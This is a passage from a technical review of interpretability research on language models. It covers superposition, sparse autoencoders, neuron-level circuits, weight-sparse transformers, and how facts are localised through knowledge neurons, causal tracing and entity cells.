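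Their calculation depends on not rescaling the shortened vector. If it is rescaled to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the output does reach 5. But the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 then also passes the test, because this network has only one output and both directions have the same connected part. The test therefore cannot distinguish the two directions in the example meant to explain it, although it does distinguish the two directions in GPT-2.

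Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the axes of the three-neuron layer can make the suspect direction look like the true one. But they argue that in a real model the boundaries between heads and feed-forward blocks are meaningful, because these parts do different kinds of work. Calling a direction illusory therefore assumes a particular way of dividing the model into parts, as does any claim that information is localised.

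Wu and colleagues also criticised the use of the margin. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the margin shrinks by about half but the answer stays the same. They think a search has failed if the direction it finds changes only 4% of answers. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several parts often share a signal, so changing three parts together could reverse the answer even if changing each one alone only halves the margin. In a related experiment on facts, they had trained each direction on a single pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues reasonably objected that such a direction would probably not work for other pairs. That objection does not apply to the name task, where Makelov and colleagues tested on new names and sentences.

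The two groups agree about where the signal is. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, their directions changed about 70% of answers in the residual stream and 4% in the feed-forward block. They also searched within the attention heads of layer 8. No single head changed any answers, the two most important heads together changed fewer than 20%, and the full effect required all of them. They concluded that the position of the name is distributed across the heads, even though it lies along one direction in the residual stream. But a head that reduces the margin without reversing it changes no answers, so several heads could each carry a complete but weak copy of the signal. This result therefore cannot distinguish a distributed code from a redundant one.

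## Features spread over many neurons but lying along single directions

In GPT-2's name task, one direction in the residual stream controlled many of the answers, although no single attention head did. If features generally lie along directions, a network can represent more features than it has neurons, because directions can overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a very small network to find out when training produces this arrangement, which they call superposition.

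### Packing features into too few neurons

The input to this network is a list *x* of *n* features. Each feature is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix *W* compresses the list into a smaller number of neurons, *h* = *Wx*, and the same matrix, transposed, tries to recover it:

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

The function ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, and *b* is a list of learned constants. Each column of *W* is the direction of one feature. Training minimises the squared differences between *x* and *x*′, giving more weight to the more important features.

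Without the ReLU, the network does best by storing only the most important features, as many as it has neurons. With the ReLU, what it stores depends on how often the features are active. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store five features in two neurons. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles to each other. When each was active 20% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 10%, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon.

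The smallest case shows why rare features favour sharing. Suppose two features, each active with probability *p* and then uniform between 0 and 1, share one neuron with weights +1 and −1. The neuron's value is *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, and with no bias the outputs are ReLU(*h*) and ReLU(−*h*). If only the first feature is active, at 0.7, the neuron is 0.7 and the outputs are 0.7 and 0, which is exactly right. If only the second is active, the neuron is −0.7 and the outputs are again right. Errors occur only when both are active. With values of 0.7 and 0.2, for example, the neuron is 0.5, the outputs are 0.5 and 0, and each is wrong by 0.2. In general, both outputs are wrong by the smaller of the two values, and the average square of that smaller value is 1/6. The expected squared error is therefore

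*p*² × (1/6 + 1/6) = *p*²/3

The alternative is to give the neuron to one feature and drop the other, which means always outputting 0 for it. The error is then *p*/3. At *p* = 0.1, sharing the neuron gives an error of 0.0033 and dropping a feature gives 0.033, ten times as much. (With a bias, the network could output the dropped feature's average instead of 0, but that would only lower the error to 0.031.)

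The ReLU is essential here. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same neuron with features that are either on or off. Reading the neuron through a ReLU recovers 1 − *p*/(1 − *p*) of each feature's variance, which is 89% at *p* = 0.1 and 99% at *p* = 0.01. A linear readout never recovers more than 50%, however rare the features are. Most of the probes in earlier sections were linear, so a low score does not prove that the information is missing.

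Superposition fails when too many features are active together. Three features can share two neurons if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When only one is active, it contributes −½ of its value to each of the other two outputs, and the ReLU removes these negative values, so the active feature is recovered exactly. But when all three are equally active, their directions cancel and both neurons are zero, so no readout can distinguish this case from the one where none is active. Trained toy networks reduce this risk by arranging features so that those that tend to occur together lie at right angles and those that never occur together point in opposite directions.

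The number of features that fit therefore depends on how many are active at once and on how the network reads them. According to Shi and colleagues, the number of neurons needed for a single linear map to recover every combination of *k* active features grows nearly with *k*². For an algorithm that searches for the sparsest explanation of the activity, the number needed grows roughly with *k*. The next layer reads its input with only one matrix multiplication and one non-linear step, so it may not be able to use everything that such an algorithm could recover. Computing new features from packed ones can also take more neurons than storing them.

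### When features line up with neurons

Rotating the hidden neurons of this toy network changes nothing, as in the opening example of tense and number. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained a version that applies a ReLU to the hidden neurons themselves, *h* = ReLU(*Wx*), which is closer to a feed-forward block.

This ReLU distorts features that lie at an angle to the neurons. Suppose a feature with a positive value *t* lies along the diagonal (−1,1)/√2. Before the ReLU, the two neurons are −*t*/√2 and *t*/√2. The ReLU sets the first to zero. When the network reads along the two diagonals, it gets *t*/2 for the active feature and *t*/2 for the other one, which was inactive. A feature that lies along the positive axis of one neuron passes through the ReLU unchanged.

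Elhage and colleagues gave this version ten features and five neurons, and kept the best of 1,000 networks at each level of sparsity. When features were active at least half the time, each neuron represented one feature. When they were active 20 to 50% of the time, the three most important features had their own neurons and the other two neurons shared three more features. At 4% or less, each feature corresponded to a pair of neurons. Five neurons form exactly ten pairs, so training had produced the pair code described in the first section. The result depends on whether the ReLU's effect, which favours one neuron per feature, is stronger than the effect of having many rare features, which favours sharing.

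A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is called polysemantic. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that such neurons are unavoidable when features outnumber neurons, because each feature cannot then have its own neuron. But neurons can be polysemantic even when features do not outnumber them. Shi and colleagues note that a 45-degree rotation, like the one in the opening example, makes neurons polysemantic without making any directions overlap. They therefore define superposition by whether the features' directions overlap and whether the features can still be recovered, neither of which rotation affects. The neuron of Dalvi and colleagues that responds to *no*, *not* and *appeal* is polysemantic, but by this definition it is not in itself evidence of superposition.

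### Superposition and model size

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used a similar toy network to explain why larger language models make better predictions. They controlled the amount of superposition by changing how training adjusts the length of each feature's direction. With weak superposition, the network represented only the most common features, so most of its error came from the features it ignored. How fast the error fell as the network grew depended on how common those features were. With strong superposition, the network represented every feature, and the error came from overlaps between directions. In a space of *m* dimensions, the squared overlap between two well-separated directions is about 1/*m*, so doubling the width halved the error for many distributions of feature frequency.

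Liu and colleagues tested this prediction on language models from four families, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They fitted the models' loss to a constant plus a term proportional to 1/*m*^*α* and obtained *α* = 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted value of 1. The squared overlaps between the models' output vectors for different words also fell roughly as 1/*m*.

The overlaps are weaker evidence than they seem, because random directions in *m* dimensions also have an average squared overlap of 1/*m*. The study also counts each vocabulary item as one feature, although the features of interest in a language model are mostly more abstract. Wider models usually have more layers, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the loss must come from processing in those layers, which their toy network leaves out. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) extends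 this kind of theory from network size to the course of training. Without superposition, how fast its model learns also depends on the statistics of the data.

### Sparse autoencoders

In a toy network, the experimenter chooses the features and can read their directions from *W*. In a language model, both are unknown. The usual tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few items in a long list, or dictionary. For an activation vector *x*, it computes

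*f* = ReLU(*E*(*x* − *b*) + *c*) and *x̂* = *Df* + *b*

and the basic version of its training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σ *f*ᵢ

The first term measures how badly the reconstruction *x̂* matches the original. The second is the L1 penalty from the probes of Dalvi and colleagues, which keeps most entries of *f* at zero. The columns of *D* have length 1, so the autoencoder cannot reduce the penalty by making *f* small and *D* large. Training uses no labels. A learned feature is one entry in the dictionary, with a row of *E* that detects it, a number *f*ᵢ that measures how active it is, and a column of *D* that gives its direction. Researchers usually work out what an entry means by looking at the texts that activate it most.

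One dictionary entry can involve hundreds of neurons. Suppose its direction has the value 0.05 at each of 400 neurons and 0 elsewhere, which gives it a length of √(400 × 0.05²) = 1. When *f*ᵢ is 10, each of those neurons shifts by 0.5. Projecting onto this direction recovers the full 10, and removing any one neuron lowers the result by only 0.025. The feature is distributed over neurons but perfectly localised to a single direction. *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* reports that real entries are typically combinations of "extremely many neurons".

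In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to a one-layer language model whose feed-forward block had 512 neurons. They studied a dictionary of 4,096 entries in detail, and in a blind comparison these were much easier to interpret than the neurons. One entry responded to Arabic script. Examining neurons one at a time would not have revealed it, because the most closely related neuron responded to a mixture of non-English languages. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which Anthropic first published in 2024, extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with dictionaries of up to 34 million entries, one of which represented the Golden Gate Bridge.

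Later versions changed how the autoencoder keeps its activity sparse. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) describes one version that sets the number of active entries directly and another, JumpReLU, that reconstructs the activations better at a given level of sparsity. Transcoders use the same idea to imitate what a feed-forward block does instead of reconstructing its activations. They replace the block with a wider one in which few neurons are active at a time.

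### Objections to learned features

The number of features in a dictionary depends partly on the size the researcher chose. Where a small dictionary has one entry for a subject, a larger one may have several for parts of that subject, which Bricken and colleagues called feature splitting. They found that the new entries have similar directions, so a larger dictionary may describe the same content in finer detail. If so, a dictionary of 34 million entries is not evidence that a model has 34 million features.

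Absorption is more troublesome because it leaves gaps in features that otherwise look reliable. David Chanin and colleagues described it in 2024 in features that represent a word's first letter. Suppose one direction means "starts with S" and another, at right angles to it, identifies the word *short*, each with strength 1. Two separate entries can represent *short* at a penalty of 2*λ*. A single entry along the diagonal between the two directions represents it equally well with an activation of √2, at a penalty of about 1.41*λ*. Training therefore favours the combined entry, and the entry for "starts with S" stays at zero for *short*. The penalty causes the gap in this example, since the language model still represents the first letter of *short* along the same direction as for other words starting with S.

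Autoencoders also leave part of the activity unexplained. In 2024, a team at OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million entries on GPT-4. When they replaced the model's activations with the reconstructions, it predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Joshua Engels, Logan Riggs and Max Tegmark examined such errors in other models and found that a linear map from the original activations could predict about half of the error vector. The errors therefore have some structure, which a better dictionary might partly capture. But larger dictionaries mostly failed on the same passages as smaller ones, so adding more entries may not be enough.

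Another objection is that the method finds features that training did not create. In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Transformers with random weights, and automatic tests rated the resulting features about as interpretable as those from trained models. Shi and colleagues found that autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several tests. Part of the explanation may be that a random network still gives each word its own vector, so features that respond to a particular word can exist without any learning. Zhang and Bowman similarly found that probes could recover plenty of information about words from untrained LSTMs. These results cast more doubt on the tests than on the features themselves. Shi and colleagues argue that a clear description of when a feature is active does not show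 that the network uses it, and that showing this would require an intervention.

Some features also need more than one direction. Engels and colleagues found in 2024 that several language models represent the days of the week around a circle. If the days are equally spaced, day *k* lies at (cos(2π*k*/7), sin(2π*k*/7)), so all seven fit in two dimensions. A sparse autoencoder may use a separate entry for each day, which hides that Monday lies between Sunday and Tuesday. Such a feature can still be spread over many neurons, because a plane can run across hundreds of them just as a line can.

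Finally, simpler methods often work better than autoencoders. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes on autoencoder features with ordinary probes on 113 datasets. The autoencoder probes sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods gave no consistent improvement. In the same year, *AxBench* found that the difference of means detected concepts better than autoencoder features did, and that prompting the model was a better way to steer its output. These simpler methods require someone to name the property in advance, and the probes and the difference of means also require labelled examples. An autoencoder can reveal features that nobody thought to look for, so these comparisons do not test its main advantage.

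Besides splitting and absorption, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists three other instabilities: dictionary entries that are never active, duplicate entries, and entries that change with the random seed. If two dictionaries trained on the same activations differ, at least some of their directions reflect the autoencoder rather than the language model.

### Small circuits of ordinary neurons

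Many researchers turned to autoencoders because they believed individual neurons were too hard to interpret. Arora, Wu and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce tested this belief in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026). They looked for circuits, which are sets of parts that together produce a particular behaviour. Their main test was subject-verb agreement in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. For example, after *The secretaries near the cars*, the model should prefer *have* to *has*.

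To test a circuit, they replaced every unit outside it with its average value and measured how far the score of the right verb exceeded that of the wrong one. If *m*(*C*) is this margin with only the circuit *C* left intact, *m*(∅) the margin with every unit replaced and *m*(*M*) the margin of the whole model, then

faithfulness = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*M*) − *m*(∅))

The second measure, completeness, uses the same formula but replaces the circuit and keeps the rest of the model. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it is sufficient by itself, and a completeness of 0, because the rest of the model cannot perform the task without it. Measuring completeness guards against the mistake in the example of neurons A and B, where one copy was sufficient but a spare remained.

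Earlier comparisons had used the output of each feed-forward block, whose coordinates are those of the residual stream. Arora and colleagues instead used the neurons inside the block, just after the non-linear step, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They also changed how they selected neurons, scoring each by the difference between its values on the singular and plural sentences, multiplied by an estimate of how strongly it affects the margin. They calculated this estimate by holding the model's non-linear parts fixed, which made the model linear for that one sentence. With both changes, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, matching circuits built from autoencoder features.

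The study counts a neuron separately at each word position, but 200 is still a tiny share of the model's roughly 459,000 feed-forward neurons. It is a lot, though, for a single yes-or-no distinction like grammatical number. Lakretz and colleagues found that two units carried number in their LSTM, although that was a far simpler network. "Sparse" here means that most neurons are irrelevant to the task. The answer can still be spread over many neurons, and those neurons may have other functions.

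Arora and colleagues also studied two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found 257 neurons with a large effect on this answer and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which formed six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. Only the intervention on the "state" group left the model's top answer unchanged. For most of 50 such questions, changing one neuron in layer 23 made the model name the state instead of its capital. The groups support the idea that the model works through the intermediate step, but they leave out more than 90% of the neurons in the circuit.

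A more recent study, *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models* (Nordfors, 2026), found that much larger sets of neurons affect the model selectively. The model had to read a text and name both its subject and the general pattern it describes, such as a tipping point. Zeroing about 4% of the 1.1 million feed-forward neurons in Qwen3.8-27B made the model lose the pattern but keep the subject, and zeroing a different set did the reverse. Zeroing as many random neurons changed neither answer. Most of the neurons contributed to several patterns, subjects and languages, so the selectivity came from the set as a whole. This is close to Hinton and colleagues' definition of a distributed code.

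But Nordfors does not disclose how he found the sets, and he shows the effect on only a few chosen texts. The damage may also be broader than the loss of one pattern. Without the tipping-point neurons, the model called a sensible text about collapsing ecosystems "complete nonsense", and the test still counted its answer about the subject as correct.

### Training networks with few connections

A developer can also train a network to spread information less. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI with small language models trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron in such a model connects to only a few others, which makes it harder to spread one concept over many neurons.

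They then gave the models 20 simple tasks and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one, replacing the rest of the model with its average values. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit from the full model badly damaged its performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

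One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 parts and 9 connections. In the first layer, one neuron is positive for both kinds of quotation mark, while another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. Gao and colleagues also used this kind of detailed understanding to predict mistakes. A circuit for nested lists averages a signal over the whole text, so they expected a very long list to dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar capability.

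Whether the two quotation neurons form a distributed or a localised code depends on which features one counts. The first neuron computes roughly *d* + *s* and the second *d* − *s*, where *d* stands for a double mark and *s* for a single one. The code is distributed if the features are "double" and "single", as in the 45-degree rotation in the first section, but perfectly localised if they are "is a quotation mark" and "which kind". The second description is more useful here because the attention head reads these two quantities separately.

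Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match the best models. For more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several parts that also did other things, though much less than in ordinary models. Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models to imitate ordinary ones layer by layer. When they changed the quotation type inside the sparse model and translated that change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other quotation mark. This suggests that the two models represent the distinction in related ways.

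In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one weight at a time to zero, collected the passages where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a rule for when that weight matters. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. They counted a rule as good if this recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, while restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most 25%. The rule also had to work on new text.

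By this standard, 15% of the non-zero weights in OpenAI's sparse model had a reliable description, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary model. These two models differ in much more than sparsity. In a closer comparison between two models with the same architecture, both trained on simple stories, the figures were 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the ordinary one. Sparse training therefore makes more weights interpretable, but most of the non-zero weights still have no short description. The rules also specify only when a weight matters, not what it does.

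### Is the spread in the network or in the axes?

Rotating the axes of the residual stream doesn't change what the model computes, so the number of neurons a feature covers there depends mostly on the choice of axes. However, rotation cannot remove superposition. If a layer represents five features in two dimensions, no choice of axes gives each feature its own neuron, because rotation doesn't change the overlaps between the features' directions.

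For feed-forward neurons, the non-linear step fixes the axes, so the number of neurons that a feature covers is a property of the network. If these axes meant nothing, separately trained models would be unlikely to develop matching neurons. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, looked for such matches between language models from different families, much as Bau and colleagues had done with translation models. They compared feed-forward neurons on about 10 million tokens of text and counted two neurons as a match if each was the other's closest counterpart. Untrained networks had few matches, and larger untrained networks did not consistently have more.

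In trained models, the number of matching neurons grew in proportion to the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. A model with 50 times as many neurons therefore has about 7 to 15 times as many matching ones, and their share falls to between 14 and 31% of what it was. The matching neurons also became more selective in larger models, while the others remained mixed. Dravid and colleagues explain this with a theory in which the most useful features get their own neurons and the growing number of less useful ones share the rest, in combinations that differ from model to model. If the theory is right, larger language models have both more localised features and more distributed ones. But the search only finds neurons that match one to one, so it would miss a feature that has its own neuron in one model and is split between two in another.

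## Where language models store facts

A translation encoder can often determine a verb's tense from its ending. But the prompt *The capital of Ireland is* does not contain the answer, so a language model that continues with *Dublin* must get it from its weights. To locate a fact, researchers therefore have to look for the weights that produce it as well as the activations that carry it.

### Feed-forward blocks as key-value memories

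Most searches begin in the feed-forward blocks, which contain about two thirds of a typical Transformer's weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, described each block as a memory made of pairs of vectors. Neuron *i* has a key *k*ᵢ, which detects a pattern in the input *x*, and a value *v*ᵢ, which the neuron adds to the output. Leaving out constants, the block computes

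*y* = Σᵢ ReLU(*x*·*k*ᵢ) *v*ᵢ

If *x*·*k*ᵢ is 2 for the first neuron, 0.5 for the second and negative for all the others, the output is 2*v*₁ + 0.5*v*₂. (These keys and values are separate from those of attention heads.)

Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia, with 4,096 neurons in each block. For 160 randomly chosen neurons, they collected the 25 texts that activated the neuron most and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average, and these patterns covered 65 to 80% of the texts. Patterns in the lower layers mostly concerned wording, such as ending in *substitutes*. From layer 10 upwards, more of them concerned subject matter, such as television programmes.

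Geva and colleagues then checked whether a neuron's value predicts the word that follows its pattern. They multiplied each value by the model's output matrix, as Ruiz Wilson later did with a translation model, and compared the top word with the actual next word in the text that activated the neuron most. The two almost never matched in the lower ten layers, but matched for up to 3.5% of neurons in the upper ones. The rate expected by chance is 0.0004%, so the link between keys and values is real, but weak for most neurons.

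Even the study that introduced the memory picture suggests that a block's output is usually distributed over many neurons. A typical text activated between 10 and 50% of a block's neurons, and in at least 68% of cases the block's top word was not the top word of any of its neurons. Most of the exceptions involved very common words such as *the*. Geva and colleagues expected their findings to hold in translation models too, but did not test this. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), for example, still uses the memory picture.

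### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons behind individual facts in a BERT model with 36,864 feed-forward neurons. They gave the model sentences such as *The capital of Ireland is* followed by a blank, and scored each neuron at the blank by

Attr(*w*) = *w̄* ∫₀¹ *P*′(*αw̄*) d*α*

where *w̄* is the neuron's normal value, *P*(*w*) is the probability of the right answer when the neuron has the value *w*, and *P*′ is the rate at which that probability changes. They approximated the integral in 20 steps. Because the formula varies only one neuron, the integral adds up to *P*(*w̄*) − *P*(0), which is the loss from setting that neuron to zero. The score therefore misses spare copies, just as single ablations do.

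For each sentence, Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored at least 20% of the highest score. To remove neurons that respond only to the wording, they repeated this with about nine wordings of each fact and kept the neurons that appeared for at least 70% of the wordings. They then adjusted the 70% threshold until the average for each kind of fact was between two and five neurons. The figure of 4.13 neurons per fact therefore largely reflects this procedure.

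Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their values raised it by 31%. Making the same changes to neurons chosen by how active they were changed the probability by less than 2%. The neurons were also fairly specific. Facts about different relations, such as a capital and a birthplace, shared only 0.09 neurons on average. Two facts about the same relation shared 1.23, so some of the neurons may represent "capital of" rather than anything about Ireland. A 29% drop also leaves most of the probability in place, so a model that gave *Dublin* a probability of 0.50 would still give it about 0.36.

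*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used the same method to find neurons for grammar. When BERT had to choose between *this* or *that* and *these* or *those*, the search found one neuron for the singular and one for the plural. It found the plural neuron for every pairing of a noun with *these* or *those*. Suppressing that neuron also made *both* and *several* less likely, although the search had not used those words. By several measures, grammar was about as localised as facts, and the neurons for both were in the same upper layers.

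Suppressing the plural neuron also made *scattered* less likely. *Scattered* can modify a singular noun, as in *scattered rioting*, but it appears more often with plural nouns, so the neuron seems to reflect which words occur together rather than a rule of grammar. Suppressing the neurons reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices. Niu and colleagues concluded that feed-forward blocks store "token expression patterns", not knowledge.

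The grammar results are good evidence that the method does not specifically detect facts. The small number of reversals is weaker evidence, because redundancy would also keep the loss of one neuron from changing the model's choice. How much the objection matters depends on what counts as knowledge. Niu and colleagues expect a model that knows Ottawa is Canada's capital to handle the fact in reverse and with synonyms, not just to raise the probability of one word.

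The method also works poorly on some newer models. *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts* (Chen, Dejl and Toni, 2025) adapted it to multiple-choice questions on school subjects in Llama-2-7B. Changing the neurons it selected affected unrelated questions as much as the intended ones. Some high-scoring neurons promoted option letters such as A and B. After discounting neurons that recurred across many questions, the researchers obtained about 13 neurons per question. Suppressing these affected the intended questions 5.6 times as much as unrelated ones.

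### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for facts by damaging the input and repairing one internal state at a time. They ran GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, three times on each prompt. For *The Space Needle is in downtown*, they first recorded every hidden state in a normal run, where the answer is *Seattle*. In the second run, they added random noise to the vectors for *The Space Needle*, which usually spoiled the answer. The third run had the same noise, but they restored one hidden state to its recorded value. The effect of that state is

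indirect effect = *P*(answer | noise, one state restored) − *P*(answer | noise)

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state of the subject's last token (a word or piece of a word) at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, almost half the loss. Restoring states just before the answer also had large effects, as expected, but Meng and colleagues were surprised to find a second peak so early in the sentence.

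Like probe accuracy, an effect at layer 15 does not show which layers up to that point supplied the fact, so Meng and colleagues also restored the feed-forward and attention contributions separately. At the subject's last token, feed-forward contributions recovered up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6.

In another test, the researchers restored a state but held the later feed-forward outputs at that word to their values from the noisy run. Restoring states in the lowest layers then lost its effect, while restoring states in higher layers kept most of it. The early layers seem to identify the subject, and feed-forward blocks in the middle layers seem to supply its properties. Attention then copies those properties to the end of the sentence.

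This account localises a fact to a range of layers and to one word, but not to particular neurons. Meng and colleagues treat the second matrix *W* of a feed-forward block as a store whose keys are whole patterns of activations *k*, so that *Wk* = *v*. Suppose two neurons together store one fact about each of two subjects, whose keys are *k*₁ = (1,1)/√2 and *k*₂ = (−1,1)/√2. (Real feed-forward neurons rarely have large negative values, but they make the arithmetic simpler here.) If the first neuron writes (*v*₁ − *v*₂)/√2 and the second writes (*v*₁ + *v*₂)/√2, the block outputs *v*₁ for the first subject and *v*₂ for the second. Without the first neuron, it outputs (*v*₁ + *v*₂)/2 for both, because each fact is spread across the two neurons.

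The average over 1,000 facts may also hide large differences between them. Niu and colleagues repeated the tracing on grammatical patterns and found no clear division between an early and a late site. Many individual facts did not show one either.

Dai and colleagues found most knowledge neurons in the top layers of BERT, while Meng and colleagues found the important states in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL. The two studies used different models and also looked at different words. Dai and colleagues examined only the blank, where the model produces the answer, while the early peak in GPT-2 XL was at the subject. The neurons that help to express *Dublin* at the end of the computation may not be the ones that retrieved it.

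### The same fact in different words

By keeping only neurons that most wordings share, Dai and colleagues assumed that a fact has the same neurons however one asks about it. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested this assumption in GPT-2, LLaMA2-7b and LLaMA3-8b. They found the neurons for each wording separately and calculated

consistency = (neurons found for more than one wording) / (neurons found for any wording)

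If three wordings lead to the neuron sets {1,2,3}, {3,4} and {5,6}, only neuron 3 of the six appears more than once, so the consistency is 1/6, or about 0.17.

Three localisation methods agreed in classifying 42% of facts as inconsistent in GPT-2, 55% in LLaMA2-7b and 77% in LLaMA3-8b. These percentages depend on a cut-off the researchers chose, but the scores themselves were low. In LLaMA3-8b, inconsistent facts averaged 0.03 and "consistent" ones only 0.16 to 0.19, much like the example.

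Erasing neurons had similarly narrow effects. When Chen and colleagues zeroed the weights of the neurons found for one wording of an inconsistent fact in LLaMA3-8b, the effect hardly carried over to other wordings, with a score of 0.04 out of 1. Zeroing the neurons for all wordings raised the score to 0.40 but more than doubled the model's perplexity on ordinary text.

Chen and colleagues also reduced the attention paid to the words that received the most. This lowered the activation of the neurons for the wording in use but had little effect on neurons for other wordings. They concluded that neurons correspond to questions rather than facts, and that attention selects which neurons the model uses.

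One possible explanation is redundancy. *One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024) describes earlier research on "degenerate" knowledge neurons, in which separate subsets can each express the same fact. Another possibility is that the fact is stored in one broad pattern and each search finds a different part of it. Agreement between the three methods does not rule this out, because all three use versions of Dai and colleagues' integral and may share its limitations. In either case, the few neurons found with one question do not fully show where the model stores the answer.

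### Entity cells

Yona and colleagues looked for entity cells, feed-forward neurons dedicated to one person, place or thing, much like the grandmother cells that Bowers defended. Their prompts kept the subject fixed and varied the relation, as in *The origin of Donald Trump* and *The location of Donald Trump*, whereas prompts that reword one fact keep both fixed.

They recorded every feed-forward neuron at the last token of the name and converted its activation to a standard score *z*, which measures how far it is from the neuron's average on 399 general prompts. They then ranked the neurons by stability:

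*S* = (mean of *z*)² / (standard deviation of *z* + *ε*)

where *ε* is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A high score requires a neuron to respond both strongly and consistently to the name. The top neuron became the candidate cell for that entity.

The study used only two prompts per entity, which Yona and colleagues acknowledge can make the choice of neuron unstable. For example, a neuron with scores of 3.00 and 3.02 ranks far above one with scores of 8 and 10 because its two scores happen to be almost equal. The ranking therefore only identifies candidates, and the evidence for entity cells comes from the interventions.

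Yona and colleagues applied the method to 200 popular entities and got the clearest results from Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers. The search covered all layers, but for 99% of the entities the top neuron was in layers 0 to 5. Most misspellings of *Barack Obama* led to the same neuron as the correct spelling. *FBI* and its full form also shared a neuron, as did *Paris* in several scripts. So these neurons must respond to more than a particular string of letters.

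Researchers tested whether the model needs a particular cell to recall facts about an entity by multiplying the cell's activation by numbers down to −3. At −3, recall of facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, on a scale adjusted for how well the model answers about unfamiliar names, while recall of facts about Trump stayed at 0.996. For 131 of the 200 entities, suppressing the entity's cell damaged recall of facts about it without disrupting the model in general. However, multiplying by −3 reverses the signal and triples it, which is a much larger change than removing it, so the test does not show that the model would forget Obama if the cell's activation were set to zero.

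The other intervention activated an entity's cell in a question that did not name the entity. For a question such as *Who is the spouse of X?*, Yona and colleagues set the hidden vector at *X* to an average over many entities and then activated the Obama cell there. They restricted the main test to the 131 entities that had passed the suppression test, and to the 109 of 262 questions that the model could answer when given the real name. An answer counted as correct if its first token was among the model's five most likely. Activating the right cell restored 63.3% of the answers, while the average vector alone and the cell of a different entity each restored 1.8%. Using more than one cell made little difference, since 41 of the 79 entities in this test passed with one cell and 42 with more.

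For each entity, Yona and colleagues tried nine injection strengths, from 1 to 200 times the normal difference between the cell's value for that entity and its average value, and reported the best one. They note that this probably makes the results look better than a fixed strength would.

A few cells also belonged to more than one entity. In the study's full list, Japan shares a cell with the Empire of Japan, Troy with Helen of Troy, and Madrid with the football club Atlético de Madrid. Both names in each pair end in the same word, which is where the method measures activation, so some cells may respond partly to that word. Comparing Obama with Trump would not reveal this overlap because their names end in different words.

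The effect was much weaker in most other models. The table gives the number of entities whose cells passed the suppression test and how many of those also passed a test with up to five injected cells.

| Model | Passed suppression test (of 200) | Also passed injection test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

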